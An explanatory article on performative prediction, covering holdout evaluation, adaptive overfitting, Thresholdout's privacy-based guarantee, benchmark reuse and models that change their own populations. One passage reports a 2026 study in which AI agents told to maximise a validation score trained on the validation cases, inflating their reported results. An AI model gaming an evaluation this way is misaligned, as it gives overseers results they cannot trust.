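# Performative prediction: evaluating models that change the population they are tested on

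## Background: what a test on held-out data measures

Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning theory about models whose use changes the thing they predict. A bank that scores loan applicants and sets interest rates by the score has some influence on who defaults. A navigation service that forecasts light traffic on a road sends drivers onto it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave the subject its mathematical framework. Such models are hard to judge by the most common method, which is to test a model on data kept out of its training. The test measures how well the model does on the population the data came from, but a model that changes its population may never be used on the original one again.

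### Population, loss and risk

A lender wants to predict which borrowers will default. For each past loan, it has recorded details about the applicant, such as income and existing debts, and whether they defaulted. These cases come from a population, which here means a probability distribution. The lender never sees the population, only a finite number of cases from it. The standard theory assumes that each case is drawn independently from the same population, so one borrower's outcome has no bearing on another's. Real loans meet this condition only roughly, since a factory closure can cause many borrowers in a town to default at once.

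A model θ turns an applicant's record into a prediction. A loss function puts a number on how bad that prediction was in a single case. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong yes-or-no prediction and 0 for a right one. The risk of the model is its average loss over the whole population D:

Risk(θ, D) = E[loss(θ; z)], where the case z comes from D.

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the probability that the model is wrong about the next applicant. In the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) write risk as a function of two arguments, the model and the population, and a model's risk is defined only once both are stated.

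The lender cannot compute the risk, because it does not know D. The average loss on the training loans is a poor substitute, because training searches for the θ that does well on exactly those loans. A model that had memorised every past loan would have a training loss of zero but might do no better than a coin toss on the next applicant. So the lender randomly splits its records into a training set, which it uses to fit the model, and a holdout set, which it keeps out of training. The average loss on the holdout set estimates the risk. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the model does not depend on the holdout cases, so estimating its error is the ordinary statistical problem of estimating a mean.

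The estimate has a sampling error, as a poll does. Suppose the model is wrong about 300 of the 2,500 loans in the holdout set, which gives an estimated risk of 12%. The variances of independent cases add up, so the total loss on n cases has n times the variance of a single case. Dividing the total by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves 1/n of the single-case variance. The standard deviation of the estimate is therefore proportional to 1/√n. For the 0-or-1 loss it is at most √(0.25/n), and Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* uses this bound to show that about 2,500 cases bring one standard deviation down to one percentage point. At an error rate of 12%, the standard deviation is about 0.65 points, so two standard deviations either way give a range from 10.7% to 13.3% (own calculation). Halving that range takes four times as many loans.

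The formula does not depend on how complex the model is, so a neural network with a billion parameters needs no larger a holdout set than a scorecard with five entries. This largely explains why the method became standard.

### Overfitting to a test set by selection

The argument fails if the lender used the holdout loans to choose which model to report. Suppose a lender tests 1,000 classifiers, all of which guess at random, on 1,000 holdout loans, half of which ended in default. Every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. The standard deviation of a score on 1,000 loans is about 1.6 percentage points, so nearly all the scores fall between 47% and 53%. The best of the 1,000 scores, however, is typically a little more than three standard deviations above the average, at about 55% (own calculation). A lender that reported this score would believe it had found a weak but real signal. On new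 loans, the classifier's accuracy would drop back to 50%.

No classifier in this example learned anything from the holdout set. Each score, taken alone, was an unbiased estimate with a valid error bar. The lender introduced the error by picking the highest score, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually one that noise has raised.

If the lender lists its k candidates before it looks at the holdout set, it can correct for this by allowing a margin of error that grows only like √(log k/n). Going from a thousand candidates to a million widens the margin by about 40% (own calculation).

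### What adaptive choice adds

Model builders rarely decide in advance which models they will test. They try a model, look at its score, change something and try again. This is adaptive choice, which means choosing the next model or question based on earlier answers from the same data. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes how it happens in machine learning competitions, where teams submit model after model and see only a score each time. Once a team changes its model because of a score, the model depends on the holdout data, even if the team has never seen a holdout case, and the classic argument for trusting the next score no longer applies.

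The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a procedure that shows how much the scores alone can reveal about the holdout labels. It scores the same thousand random guessers, discards those at or below 50%, and lets the rest decide each case by majority vote. The remaining guessers beat chance by a little over one point on average, because their guesses happened to agree with the holdout labels slightly more often than not. The vote combines these small accidental agreements. With 1,000 guessers and 1,000 cases, it scores about 72% on the holdout set (own calculation), against 55% for the best single guesser, although its true accuracy is still 50%. The thousand guessers could all have been listed in advance. Only the vote depended on earlier scores, and it accounts for most of the gap between the final holdout score and true accuracy.

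In general, this recipe produces an error that grows like √(k/n), compared with √(log k/n) for a list of k models fixed in advance. The gap comes from the number of models the analyst could end up with. A fixed list allows only k. An adaptive analyst chooses each model based on the earlier scores, and since a score on n cases can take n + 1 values, k scores can lead to about (n + 1)^k different models. The holdout set has to give accurate scores for all of them, and once k is about as large as n, that accuracy is no longer guaranteed.

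A simulation by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, is closer to how someone might build a credit score. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label unrelated to them. Their simulated analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both. She then built a classifier that combined the votes of the 500 remaining attributes with the strongest training correlations. Because she had used the holdout set to choose the attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on that set, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new cases and the sampling error for a fixed model of this kind is half a percentage point.

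Reusing test data seems to do less harm in practice than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) covers more than a hundred competitions on the Kaggle platform. It compares the public ranking, which participants could consult throughout, with a final ranking on data used only once, and finds little sign of substantial overfitting. Other researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images on which the field had tested its models for years. The models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, even though researchers had had more time to adapt the newer models to the old sets. One explanation, which *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) develops, is that real models tend to get the same cases right, so each further score gives less information about the test data than it could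 in the worst case.

However, all the models lost accuracy on the new images. The new sets followed the original collection procedure closely, but *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) acknowledges that it is often hard to argue that a new test set comes from exactly the same distribution as the old one. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* interprets the drop as evidence that models transfer poorly even to a near copy of their dataset. On that reading, a small, unintended change of population lowered accuracy more than years of test-set reuse did.

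### The two assumptions behind the test

The lender's figure of 12% therefore rests on two assumptions. The first is that nobody used the holdout loans to choose θ. The second is that future applicants will come from the same population as the holdout loans, whichever model the lender deploys.

Either assumption can fail without the other. Researchers who tune a digit recogniser against the same test images for a decade violate the assumption about the sample, but people do not change their handwriting because a new recogniser has come out. A lender can satisfy that assumption by training one model without touching its holdout set and then testing it exactly once, but its estimate can still be wrong if it uses the model in a way that changes who defaults.

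Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with interest rates. A bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a high rate to cover the risk, and the high rate makes default more likely. They offer this as a simplified example, not a measurement of how borrowers behave, and the figures below are also invented. Suppose the 2,500 holdout loans date from a time when the lender charged everyone the same rate. The model flags 20% of the applicants as future defaulters. Of the flagged borrowers, 60% defaulted, and of the others, 5% did. The model was therefore wrong about 40% of the flagged group and 5% of the rest, so its overall error rate was 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 12%.

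The lender now deploys the model, still lending to everyone but charging the flagged applicants a much higher rate. The larger instalments cause some of them to default when they would otherwise have repaid. If the default rate among them rises from 60% to 75%, the risk of the model becomes 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 9%. The model has become more accurate because more people failed to repay, with defaults among all borrowers rising from 16% to 19%. If the lender had instead offered the flagged applicants easier terms and their default rate had fallen to 45%, the risk would have been 15%, even though the model and its holdout result are the same in both cases.

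A larger holdout set would not fix this. With 250,000 loans from before the population changed, the sampling error would fall below a tenth of a percentage point, but the estimate would still be close to 12%, which is correct for the old population.

Deploying a model can change its inputs as well as the outcome it predicts. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a lender who discovers that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers. Once loans depend on footwear, all the applicants wear Oxfords. Their records change but their ability to repay does not, so the model loses whatever predictive value it had.

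Populations also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a recession. Old test results become outdated then too, but the lender can compare all its candidate models on the same new population. When the model itself drives the change, each candidate would produce its own population. The theory calls the rule that links each model to its population the distribution map. A lender that compares two new models on old loans is then ranking them on a population that neither may ever face. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that, in general, we can learn nothing from the data at hand about how a given model will perform after deployment.

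Researchers have given the two assumptions unequal attention. Adaptive choice has remedies with proven guarantees. For instance, Dwork and colleagues' algorithm Thresholdout answers the analyst's questions about the holdout set while limiting what each answer reveals, so the analyst can reuse the set for many adaptively chosen questions. Its guarantee assumes that the holdout cases are drawn independently from one distribution and that the analyst wants to know about that same distribution. This leaves open what a guarantee against overfitting to the sample still establishes when the choice of model changes the population.

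## How the reusable holdout works and what it guarantees

Thresholdout lets the analyst use the training set freely, but she learns about the holdout set only from the algorithm's answers to her questions. A question is a function q that gives every case a number between 0 and 1, and she wants to know its average over the population, written E_D[q]. If q(z) is the 0-or-1 loss of a model θ on the case z, this average is Risk(θ, D). The same format covers many other quantities, such as the share of borrowers who are under 30 and default.

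### From question to answer

Whoever runs the algorithm sets a threshold T, a noise rate σ and a budget B. For each question q, Thresholdout then takes these steps:

1. It computes the average of q over the training set and over the holdout set.
2. It adds random noise to T and compares the gap between the two averages with the result.
3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average unchanged.
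4. If the gap is above it, it returns the holdout average plus fresh noise and reduces the budget by one.

The reusable holdout stops answering once the budget reaches zero. The introduction to Dwork and colleagues' paper describes the noisy answer in step 4 as the training average plus noise, but their pseudocode and proof use the holdout average.

Suppose the lender sets T to 4 percentage points and B to 10. One scorecard misclassifies 11% of the training loans and 12% of the holdout loans. Thresholdout returns 11%, which the lender could have calculated itself, so the lender learns only that the two error rates are close. Another model has memorised the training loans and misclassifies none of them, but it misclassifies 14% of the holdout loans. Thresholdout then returns a figure such as 13.7%, and the lender's budget drops to 9.

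Thresholdout must add noise to the comparison as well as to the answer. Without noise in the comparison, the lender could multiply the second model's loss by a small factor and gradually raise that factor until the answer switched. The switch would come when the scaled gap reached exactly 4 points, so the lender could calculate the exact holdout error using one unit of budget. Thresholdout prevents this by drawing new noise for every comparison. All the noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has exponentially decaying tails. Its scale is σ for the answer, and 2σ and 4σ for two separate terms added to the threshold.

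### Why private answers prevent overfitting

The amount of noise follows from differential privacy, a definition that computer scientists developed to protect individuals whose records are in a database. A randomised algorithm A is (α, ω)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^α · P[A(S′) ∈ O] + ω.

When α and ω are small, replacing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any output. For example, replacing one of 10,000 records with values between 0 and 1 changes their average by at most 0.0001. If the algorithm adds Laplace noise of scale 0.01 to the average, the replacement makes any output at most e^0.01 times as likely, an increase of about 1% (own calculation), so α is 0.01 and ω is 0.

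When an algorithm releases several such answers, their values of α add up and the privacy guarantee weakens. With Thresholdout, α increases only when the algorithm uses some of its budget B. Over a whole session, it satisfies the definition with α = 2B/(σn) and ω = 0, where n is the size of the holdout set, regardless of the number of questions. Allowing a small positive ω makes α grow only with √B.

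*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) connected this definition to overfitting. Its argument starts from the fact that anything computed from private answers alone is itself private. This includes the analyst's next question, however she chooses it, because she has seen the holdout set only through private answers. The analyst and Thresholdout together therefore form one private algorithm that takes in a holdout set and outputs a question q.

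A question q produced in this way has about the same average on the holdout set as in the population. A simple version of the argument, which experts already knew, starts by replacing one holdout case z with a new case z′ from the same population. By the definition, the analyst would still ask each question with nearly the same probability. The expected value of q at a holdout case is therefore at most e^α times its expected value at a new case from the population. The first of these expected values is the expected holdout average, and the second is the expected population average. Since q never exceeds 1, the two differ by at most e^α − 1, which is about α when α is small.

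This bounds only the average error, whereas a guarantee for thousands of questions needs large errors to be very rare. For a question fixed in advance, the holdout average misses the population average by τ or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2τ²n). The danger is that an adaptive analyst asks q precisely because the holdout set is one of those rare misleading ones. By Bayes' rule, her asking q changes the probability of a holdout set S by the factor

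P[she asks q | S] / P[she asks q].

Replacing one record changes the numerator by a factor of at most e^α. Replacing all n records could change it by a factor of up to e^(αn), but the effects of independent records mostly cancel. For nearly all holdout sets, the logarithm of the factor is at most α²n/2 plus a term proportional to α√n. If α is no larger than τ, this change is too small to offset the rarity of misleading sets, and the probability of an error of τ or more stays below 6e^(−τ²n). An analyst who sees the holdout only through private answers therefore gets nearly the same guarantee as one who made all her decisions before the data were collected.

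### The guarantee and its premises

Lemma 24 of Dwork and colleagues' paper puts this in terms of Thresholdout's settings. The n holdout cases are independent draws from D, the questions take values between 0 and 1, and the analyst has no access to the holdout set except through Thresholdout. For each question she asks, the holdout average then lies within τ of E_D[q], except with a probability of at most δ, if either

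n ≥ max{2B/(στ), ln(6/δ)/τ²}  or  n ≥ 80·√(B·ln(1/(τδ)))/(τσ).

The lemma concerns the holdout average, which the analyst never sees directly. Theorem 25 covers the answers that she does see. Its premises are:

- The n holdout cases are independent draws from one distribution D. The training set can be any other dataset.
- The analyst asks at most k questions, each with values between 0 and 1. She may base each one on the training set and on all earlier answers, but on nothing else about the holdout set.
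- The budget B is at most k, the threshold T is 3τ/4, and the noise rate σ is τ/(96·ln(4k/δ)).
- With this σ, n satisfies one of the two conditions in Lemma 24 after τ/8 has taken the place of τ and δ/(2k) the place of δ.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every answer is within τ of E_D[q] as long as the analyst has overfitted fewer than B times. A question counts as overfitted if its training average is more than τ/2 away from E_D[q].

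With these settings, when Thresholdout returns the training average, that average differs from the holdout average by at most 3τ/4 plus noise, and the noise stays below τ/8. The holdout average is within τ/8 of the population average, so the training average is within the tolerated error τ of the population average.

Up to constants and a slowly growing factor, the required n is ln(k/δ)/τ² times the smaller of B and √B. A fixed list of k questions would already need ln(k/δ)/τ², so adaptivity multiplies that number only by the factor that depends on the budget. In practice, however, the constants matter a great deal. Suppose the lender wants every answer to be accurate to 5 percentage points with 95% probability and allows a budget of 10. For 1,000 questions, σ is about 0.00005, and the condition 2B/(σ·τ/8) requires 69 million holdout loans, while the alternative condition with √B requires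 3.5 billion.

The same paper contains a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which gives only yes-or-no answers. The lender could ask it whether the gap between training and holdout averages exceeds a threshold, and it would stop after B yes answers. Its guarantee comes from limiting the number of possible lists of answers. If at most 10 of 1,000 answers are yes, there are about 3 × 10^23 possible lists, compared with 10^301 without the limit. The holdout set has to be accurate for every question that one of these lists could lead to, and the required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of such questions. The table compares the sample sizes for an accuracy of 5 points, 95% probability and, where it applies, a budget of 10 (own calculations).

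| Method | Holdout cases for 1,000 questions | Holdout cases for 1,000,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| List of questions fixed in advance | 2,100 | 3,500 |
| New holdout set for every question | 2.1 million | 3.5 billion |
| Thresholdout, by Theorem 25 | 69 million | 112 million |
| Yes-or-no answers only, by counting | 207,000 | 450,000 |

Going from a thousand questions to a million increases the data Thresholdout requires by only about 60%, as the theory predicts. But at 1,000 questions, the theorem requires over thirty times as much data as collecting a new holdout set each time, and Thresholdout needs less data only beyond about 32,000 questions. The yes-or-no method has the same budget rule and needs about three hundred times fewer cases, though it does not correct the figures it flags. Most of the 69 million cases required therefore seem to come from the constants in the privacy proof,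 not from the difficulty of the task. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's settings for direct use.

### The simulation with Thresholdout

They reran their simulation of an analyst who picks attributes by their correlation with a random label, this time with much looser settings: a threshold of 0.04, a noise parameter of 0.01, and Gaussian instead of Laplace noise. Over 100 repetitions, the overfitting seen with the standard holdout set essentially disappeared. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 percentage points, because the algorithm reports the training accuracy whenever it is that close to the holdout accuracy.

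Sampling error explains this result. Each attribute's correlation has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each set, so the gap between the two correlations has a standard deviation of 0.014. Ignoring the added noise, only about 50 of the 10,000 attributes would have a gap above the threshold by chance (own calculation). For the rest, the analyst got back the correlation from her own training set, so her choice of attributes hardly depended on the holdout set.

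An algorithm could also avoid overfitting by giving the analyst no useful information. To test for this, Dwork and colleagues ran a version in which 20 of the 10,000 attributes were related to the label, each shifted by 0.06 standard deviations in the label's direction. The best possible classifier would be right about 61% of the time (own calculation). The analyst still found a good classifier, and the holdout set remained valid. Both simulations follow a single analyst with a simple strategy, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not establish which settings are safe in general.

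### How many questions any algorithm can answer

Thresholdout can answer so many questions because most of its answers repeat the training average. An algorithm that has to estimate every answer from the holdout set can answer far fewer. Dwork and colleagues showed in their earlier paper that adding independent noise to each average raises the limit from about n questions to roughly n².

Hardt and Ullman, and later Steinke and Ullman, proved that efficient algorithms cannot do much better. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, none can answer more than about n² adaptive questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution. The earlier paper contains a slower algorithm that answers a number of questions nearly exponential in n, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible records, which is about 10^30 with 100 yes-or-no attributes.

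Thresholdout is efficient and can still answer exponentially many questions if the budget grows more slowly than n². This is consistent with the limit because an adversary of the kind in the proof would keep asking questions for which the training set gives wrong answers, until the budget ran out.

### Cases that are not independent

The argument so far has relied on independent draws, and real loans are only roughly independent. Dwork and colleagues extend part of the guarantee to such data with a quantity called max-information. The answers Y carry at most b bits of max-information about the holdout set S if, for every possible holdout set s and every possible list of answers y,

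P[S = s | Y = y] ≤ 2^b · P[S = s].

Seeing the answers can then raise the probability of any holdout set by a factor of at most 2^b. If any question fixed in advance is misleading with probability at most p, a question chosen after seeing the answers is misleading with probability at most 2^b · p. Max-information also adds up over successive analyses, so an analyst can bound the total when combining private algorithms with ones that only keep their answers short.

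If ω is 0, a private algorithm reveals at most αn·log₂(e) bits, whatever the distribution of the dataset. The factor 2^b is then e^(αn), which is the worst case that independence ruled out earlier. To limit this factor, α has to be about τ² instead of τ. For a tolerated error of 5 points, α must therefore be 20 times smaller, which requires 20 times as many holdout cases at the same σ and B (own calculation).

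The extension also does not change p. If the holdout loans come from three towns and the borrowers in each town default together, the answer to even a question chosen in advance can be far off, and limiting what the answers reveal will not correct that error.

### How much reuse has hurt in practice

When Dwork and colleagues proposed this theory in 2015, they cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of the problem, because scores on the reused test set were often better than scores on the final one. Systematic studies have since found the problem to be milder.

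*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and by 11% to 14% on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Each point of improvement on the old set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set. If researchers had overfitted to the old images, the improvements should have been smaller on the new sets. The paper attributes the drops in accuracy to slightly harder images.

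In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, public and final scores agreed closely in all but one of the 34 Kaggle competitions that scored entries by accuracy. The top tenth of entries, which had probably adapted most to the public scores, showed somewhat larger gaps in some competitions, typically of less than one percentage point. The clearest failures occurred where the test cases were not independent draws from one distribution or where there were very few of them. In one competition, the organisers had not split the data into two comparable samples. In another, about 4,000 test cases came from only seven people, and a third had a public test set of 90 cases. By 2025, the position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* treated it as settled, if surprising, that overfitting had not been the main issue.

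*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures the effect of tuning on the test set directly, using 36,000 models trained on five benchmarks. Each run compared 30 random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and the best was picked using either a validation set or, against textbook advice, the test set. Choosing by the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a small dataset of paraphrases. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods picked the same combination. The choice of method did not change the top model on any of the five benchmarks, and the only changes in rank were two swaps between neighbouring models.

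However, these results provide little evidence about adaptive choice. The 30 combinations did not depend on earlier scores, so they are close to a fixed list, for which classical theory already predicts a small error. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that random search is a weak test and that they measured only one search, whereas benchmark reuse accumulates over years and across research groups.

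In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested the effect of adaptive choice on overfitting. They had AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude develop models for eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds, using earlier validation scores to guide each round. On all eight datasets, performance on an untouched holdout set stayed close to the validation score. They then told the agents only whether each new model beat the best one so far, and the agents did as well or slightly better.

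These one-bit answers can be analyzed with the same kind of counting argument as SparseValidate. With 5,000 validation cases, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the guaranteed margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the last. A sharper calculation for the classification tasks gives margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps were between 0 and 1.9. Ordinary amounts of data can therefore give a usable guarantee if the feedback is sparse enough.

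The outcome changed when Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation cases themselves and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The agents had often trained on the validation cases, a cruder failure than learning from scores.

The most serious recent challenge to this reassuring record concerns leaderboards that publish several scores per model. Blum and Hardt showed in 2015 that a leaderboard reveals little about its test set if it reports only clear improvements on the best score so far, which is one explanation for the lack of overfitting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) points out that this protection weakens when users can weight several criteria as they like, because many more models can then rank first under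 some weighting. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size grows only with log k. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the worst case requires about √k test cases, as many as answering every adaptive question would require.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked archived results from four collections of language model tests. Their attacker submitted thousands of random rules that sent each test prompt to one of two models, then used a majority vote to combine the rules that had scored well. They counted a false win when the combined rule came first on the reused data but not on held-out data. When the leaderboard published an overall score only if it set a new record, false wins occurred in 1% to 76% of trials, depending on the collection. When it published the separate task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on all tasks, the range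 was 88% to 100%. The combined rule never came first on the held-out data. Real developers do not submit 32,000 random rules, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development produces false wins.

Current evidence suggests that developers who work honestly and see only a single score rarely make a test set much less reliable. A guarantee like Thresholdout's is more useful when developers have a strong incentive to win or see detailed results for every submission.

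### Where the guarantee refers to one fixed population

Theorem 25 guarantees accuracy with respect to a distribution D. The holdout cases are drawn from D, and the error of each answer is its distance from an average over D, which for a model's loss is Risk(θ, D). The budget rule also depends on D, since a question counts as overfitted when its training average is far from E_D[q]. The training set, however, can come from any source, because Thresholdout uses it only to suggest an answer.

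The proof relies on the same D. It replaces a holdout case with a new one, which comes from D whichever question the analyst has asked, so the expected value of q at that case is the population average. An argument based on max-information does not need independent cases, but it still requires one probability distribution over holdout sets, which the analyst's questions cannot change.

The theorem holds for any distribution D, but all k questions must be about the same D. If the lender deploys θ and this changes who defaults, the answer it received still accurately estimates Risk(θ, D), the model's risk on the old borrowers, but not its risk on the population after deployment.

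## How a deployed model changes its population

Economists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In his 1928 habilitation thesis, Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce valid economic forecasts. A forecast published with enough authority and reach changes what people do, which changes the outcome it describes. He believed that this set predictions about society apart from predictions about nature, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount.

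### When a public forecast can come true

A quarter of a century later, Grunberg and Modigliani gave a formal reply in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). They distinguished private predictions, which influence nobody, from public ones, and asked whether a public prediction can still come true when people react to it. They studied prices, while Herbert Simon studied election forecasts in a paper from the same year.

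Simon's argument is simplest for a single number. Suppose a forecaster announces that a candidate will get a share p of the vote, and R(p) is the share she gets once voters have heard the announcement. The forecast is correct if the gap R(p) − p is zero. At p = 0 the gap is R(0), which cannot be negative, and at p = 1 it is R(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. If R is continuous, meaning that the result never jumps when the announcement changes slightly, then the gap is continuous too, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. A forecaster who announces that share will be correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods.

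For example, suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote without a forecast, but some of her supporters stay at home when she looks safe, so that a forecast of p gives her a share of R(p) = 0.70 − 0.20p. If the forecaster announces 60%, she gets 58%, but if he announces 58.3%, she gets the share he forecast (own calculation).

The argument depends on continuity. If the candidate gets 55% whenever the forecast is below 50%, and 45% otherwise, every announcement is wrong. There can also be several correct forecasts, for instance when voters flock to whoever is ahead. The forecaster can then announce any of them and see it confirmed, so a confirmed forecast does not show what would have happened without it. The theorem also does not help him find a correct forecast unless he knows R. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows, in a model of an economy under uncertainty,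 that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### The distribution map and two kinds of risk

A lender's model makes a separate prediction for each applicant, so there is no single number p to announce. The model may also be too simple to predict perfectly with any parameters, and applicants can change their records as well as their repayment. Perdomo and colleagues therefore replaced R with the distribution map D(·), where D(φ) is the population's distribution of records and outcomes that results from deploying φ.

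The performative risk of a model θ is its risk on the population that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The decoupled risk, Risk(θ, D(φ)), is the risk of θ on the population that another model φ produces. Evaluating θ on a holdout set collected while φ was in use gives an estimate of this risk.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also work for loans. Suppose half of the applicants have little in savings (x = 1) and half have a lot (x = −1). Model θ predicts that an applicant will default with probability 1/2 + θx. If the lender has deployed φ, the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εφx. Here μ is the part of the difference between the groups that exists anyway, and ε measures how strongly predictions affect defaults. With the squared difference between outcome and prediction as the loss, the decoupled risk is

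Risk(θ, D(φ)) = 1/4 − 2θ(μ + εφ) + θ².

The table shows the result for μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2 (own calculations).

| Deployed model φ | Default rates, little and large savings | Risk of θ = 0.2 | Risk of θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (predicts 50% for everyone) | 70% and 30% | 0.210 | 0.220 |
| 0.2 | 74% and 26% | 0.194 | 0.196 |
| 0.3 | 76% and 24% | 0.186 | 0.184 |

A lender that has so far used φ = 0 would find that θ = 0.2 does better than θ = 0.3 on its holdout loans. But θ = 0.2 would do worse in use, with a performative risk of 0.194 compared with 0.184 for θ = 0.3.

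### How far the population moves

Without some limit on how D(φ) varies with φ, the data from one deployment would say nothing about the next. Perdomo and colleagues limit it with the sensitivity ε. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for all models θ and φ,

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − φ‖,

where ‖θ − φ‖ is the ordinary distance between the two sets of parameters and W is the earth mover's distance. To picture W, think of the two populations as two piles of earth of equal weight. W is the least work it takes to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels.

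In the loan example, replacing φ = 0 with φ = 0.2 raises the default rate from 70% to 74% among applicants with little in savings and lowers it from 30% to 26% among the others. Changing the outcome of 4% of the cases in each group is enough to turn the old population into the new one. Outcomes are coded 0 and 1, so each change covers a distance of 1, and W is 0.04. The parameters differ by 0.2, so the ratio of W to the parameter difference is 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. This ratio is the same for every pair of models in the example, so the ε in the example's formula is exactly the sensitivity (own calculation). If ε is 0, the population does not depend on the model and the standard theory applies.

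This distance suits a theory of average loss. If two populations are a distance W apart, and a function changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the function's averages over the two populations differ by at most L·W.

The value of ε depends on the units, however, so it has no meaning on its own. A lender that records income in cents instead of euros makes any shift in income a hundred times larger. No finite ε exists if the population changes abruptly as θ varies. Suppose the lender charges a higher rate to everyone whose predicted default probability exceeds 65%. In the two-group example, a tiny change in θ around 0.15 would raise the rate for half the applicants at once. With many applicants of slightly different means, such jumps tend to average out.

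*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) raises another difficulty: the definition lets the population depend on the model's exact parameters, which borrowers rarely know. It therefore allows borrowers to respond differently to two models that have different parameters but make identical predictions for everyone, and it is hard to see why they would. For this reason, some later versions of the theory let the population depend only on what the model predicts.

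### When predictions change outcomes

Some American school districts use a model to predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate, and give those pupils extra help. The help does not alter a pupil's past grades or living situation, which are the model's inputs, but it can alter whether the pupil graduates. Researchers call this outcome performativity. In their formal definition, the distribution of records x stays the same, and the outcome y depends on the deployed model only through its prediction for that same person:

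y = g(x, f_φ(x), noise),

where f_φ(x) is the model's prediction. A pupil's chances must therefore not depend on anyone else's score. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this fails if the school has too few tutors, because help for one pupil then leaves less for another. It also fails for navigation services, since the travel time on a route depends on what the other drivers were told.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares models that predict whether a discharged patient will return to hospital with models that predict whether a patient will die. A high readmission risk can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, which makes the prediction wrong. A high risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. As with the lender's interest rates, a model looks more accurate when its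 influence is harmful and less accurate when it is helpful.

A model can also distort the data without changing anyone's behaviour. If a lender refuses every applicant it flags, it never learns which of them would have repaid, and its next dataset contains only approved loans, even if the applicants are the same as before. Fybish and Susnjak class this as a separate kind of feedback loop.

### When people change their records

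Applicants can also respond before the decision, by changing the information that the model uses. The standard account of this is strategic classification, in which D(φ) follows from what each applicant stands to gain. To draw a case from D(φ), Perdomo and colleagues take three steps:

1. They draw an applicant's record x and outcome y from a base population, as it was before anyone reacted to a model.
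2. They compute the applicant's best response, which is the record x′ that maximises u(x′, φ) − c(x′, x). Here u is the benefit of having record x′ under model φ, and c is the cost of changing x into x′.
3. They output x′ together with the original y.

Suppose an applicant can change only the number of open credit lines, x, measured in standard deviations, and the model gives x a weight of φ = 0.8 in the predicted risk. Reducing x by s lowers the score by φs, at a cost of s²/(2ε). The net benefit φs − s²/(2ε) is greatest at s = εφ, so the applicant moves from x to x − εφ. With ε = 0.5, the applicant reduces x by 0.4 standard deviations, for a benefit of 0.32 and a cost of 0.16 (own calculation). A larger ε lowers the cost of a given change. ε is also the sensitivity of the map, because two models θ and φ move each applicant to points that are ε‖θ − φ‖ apart.

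Perdomo and colleagues built a credit simulator on this rule, using 18,357 records from a Kaggle dataset. Three of the ten features change in response to the model: the use of existing credit, the number of open credit lines and the number of property loans. They assume that changing these features doesn't affect whether an applicant repays. That assumption is reasonable for a feature like Oxford shoes, but paying off debts may well make an applicant more likely to repay.

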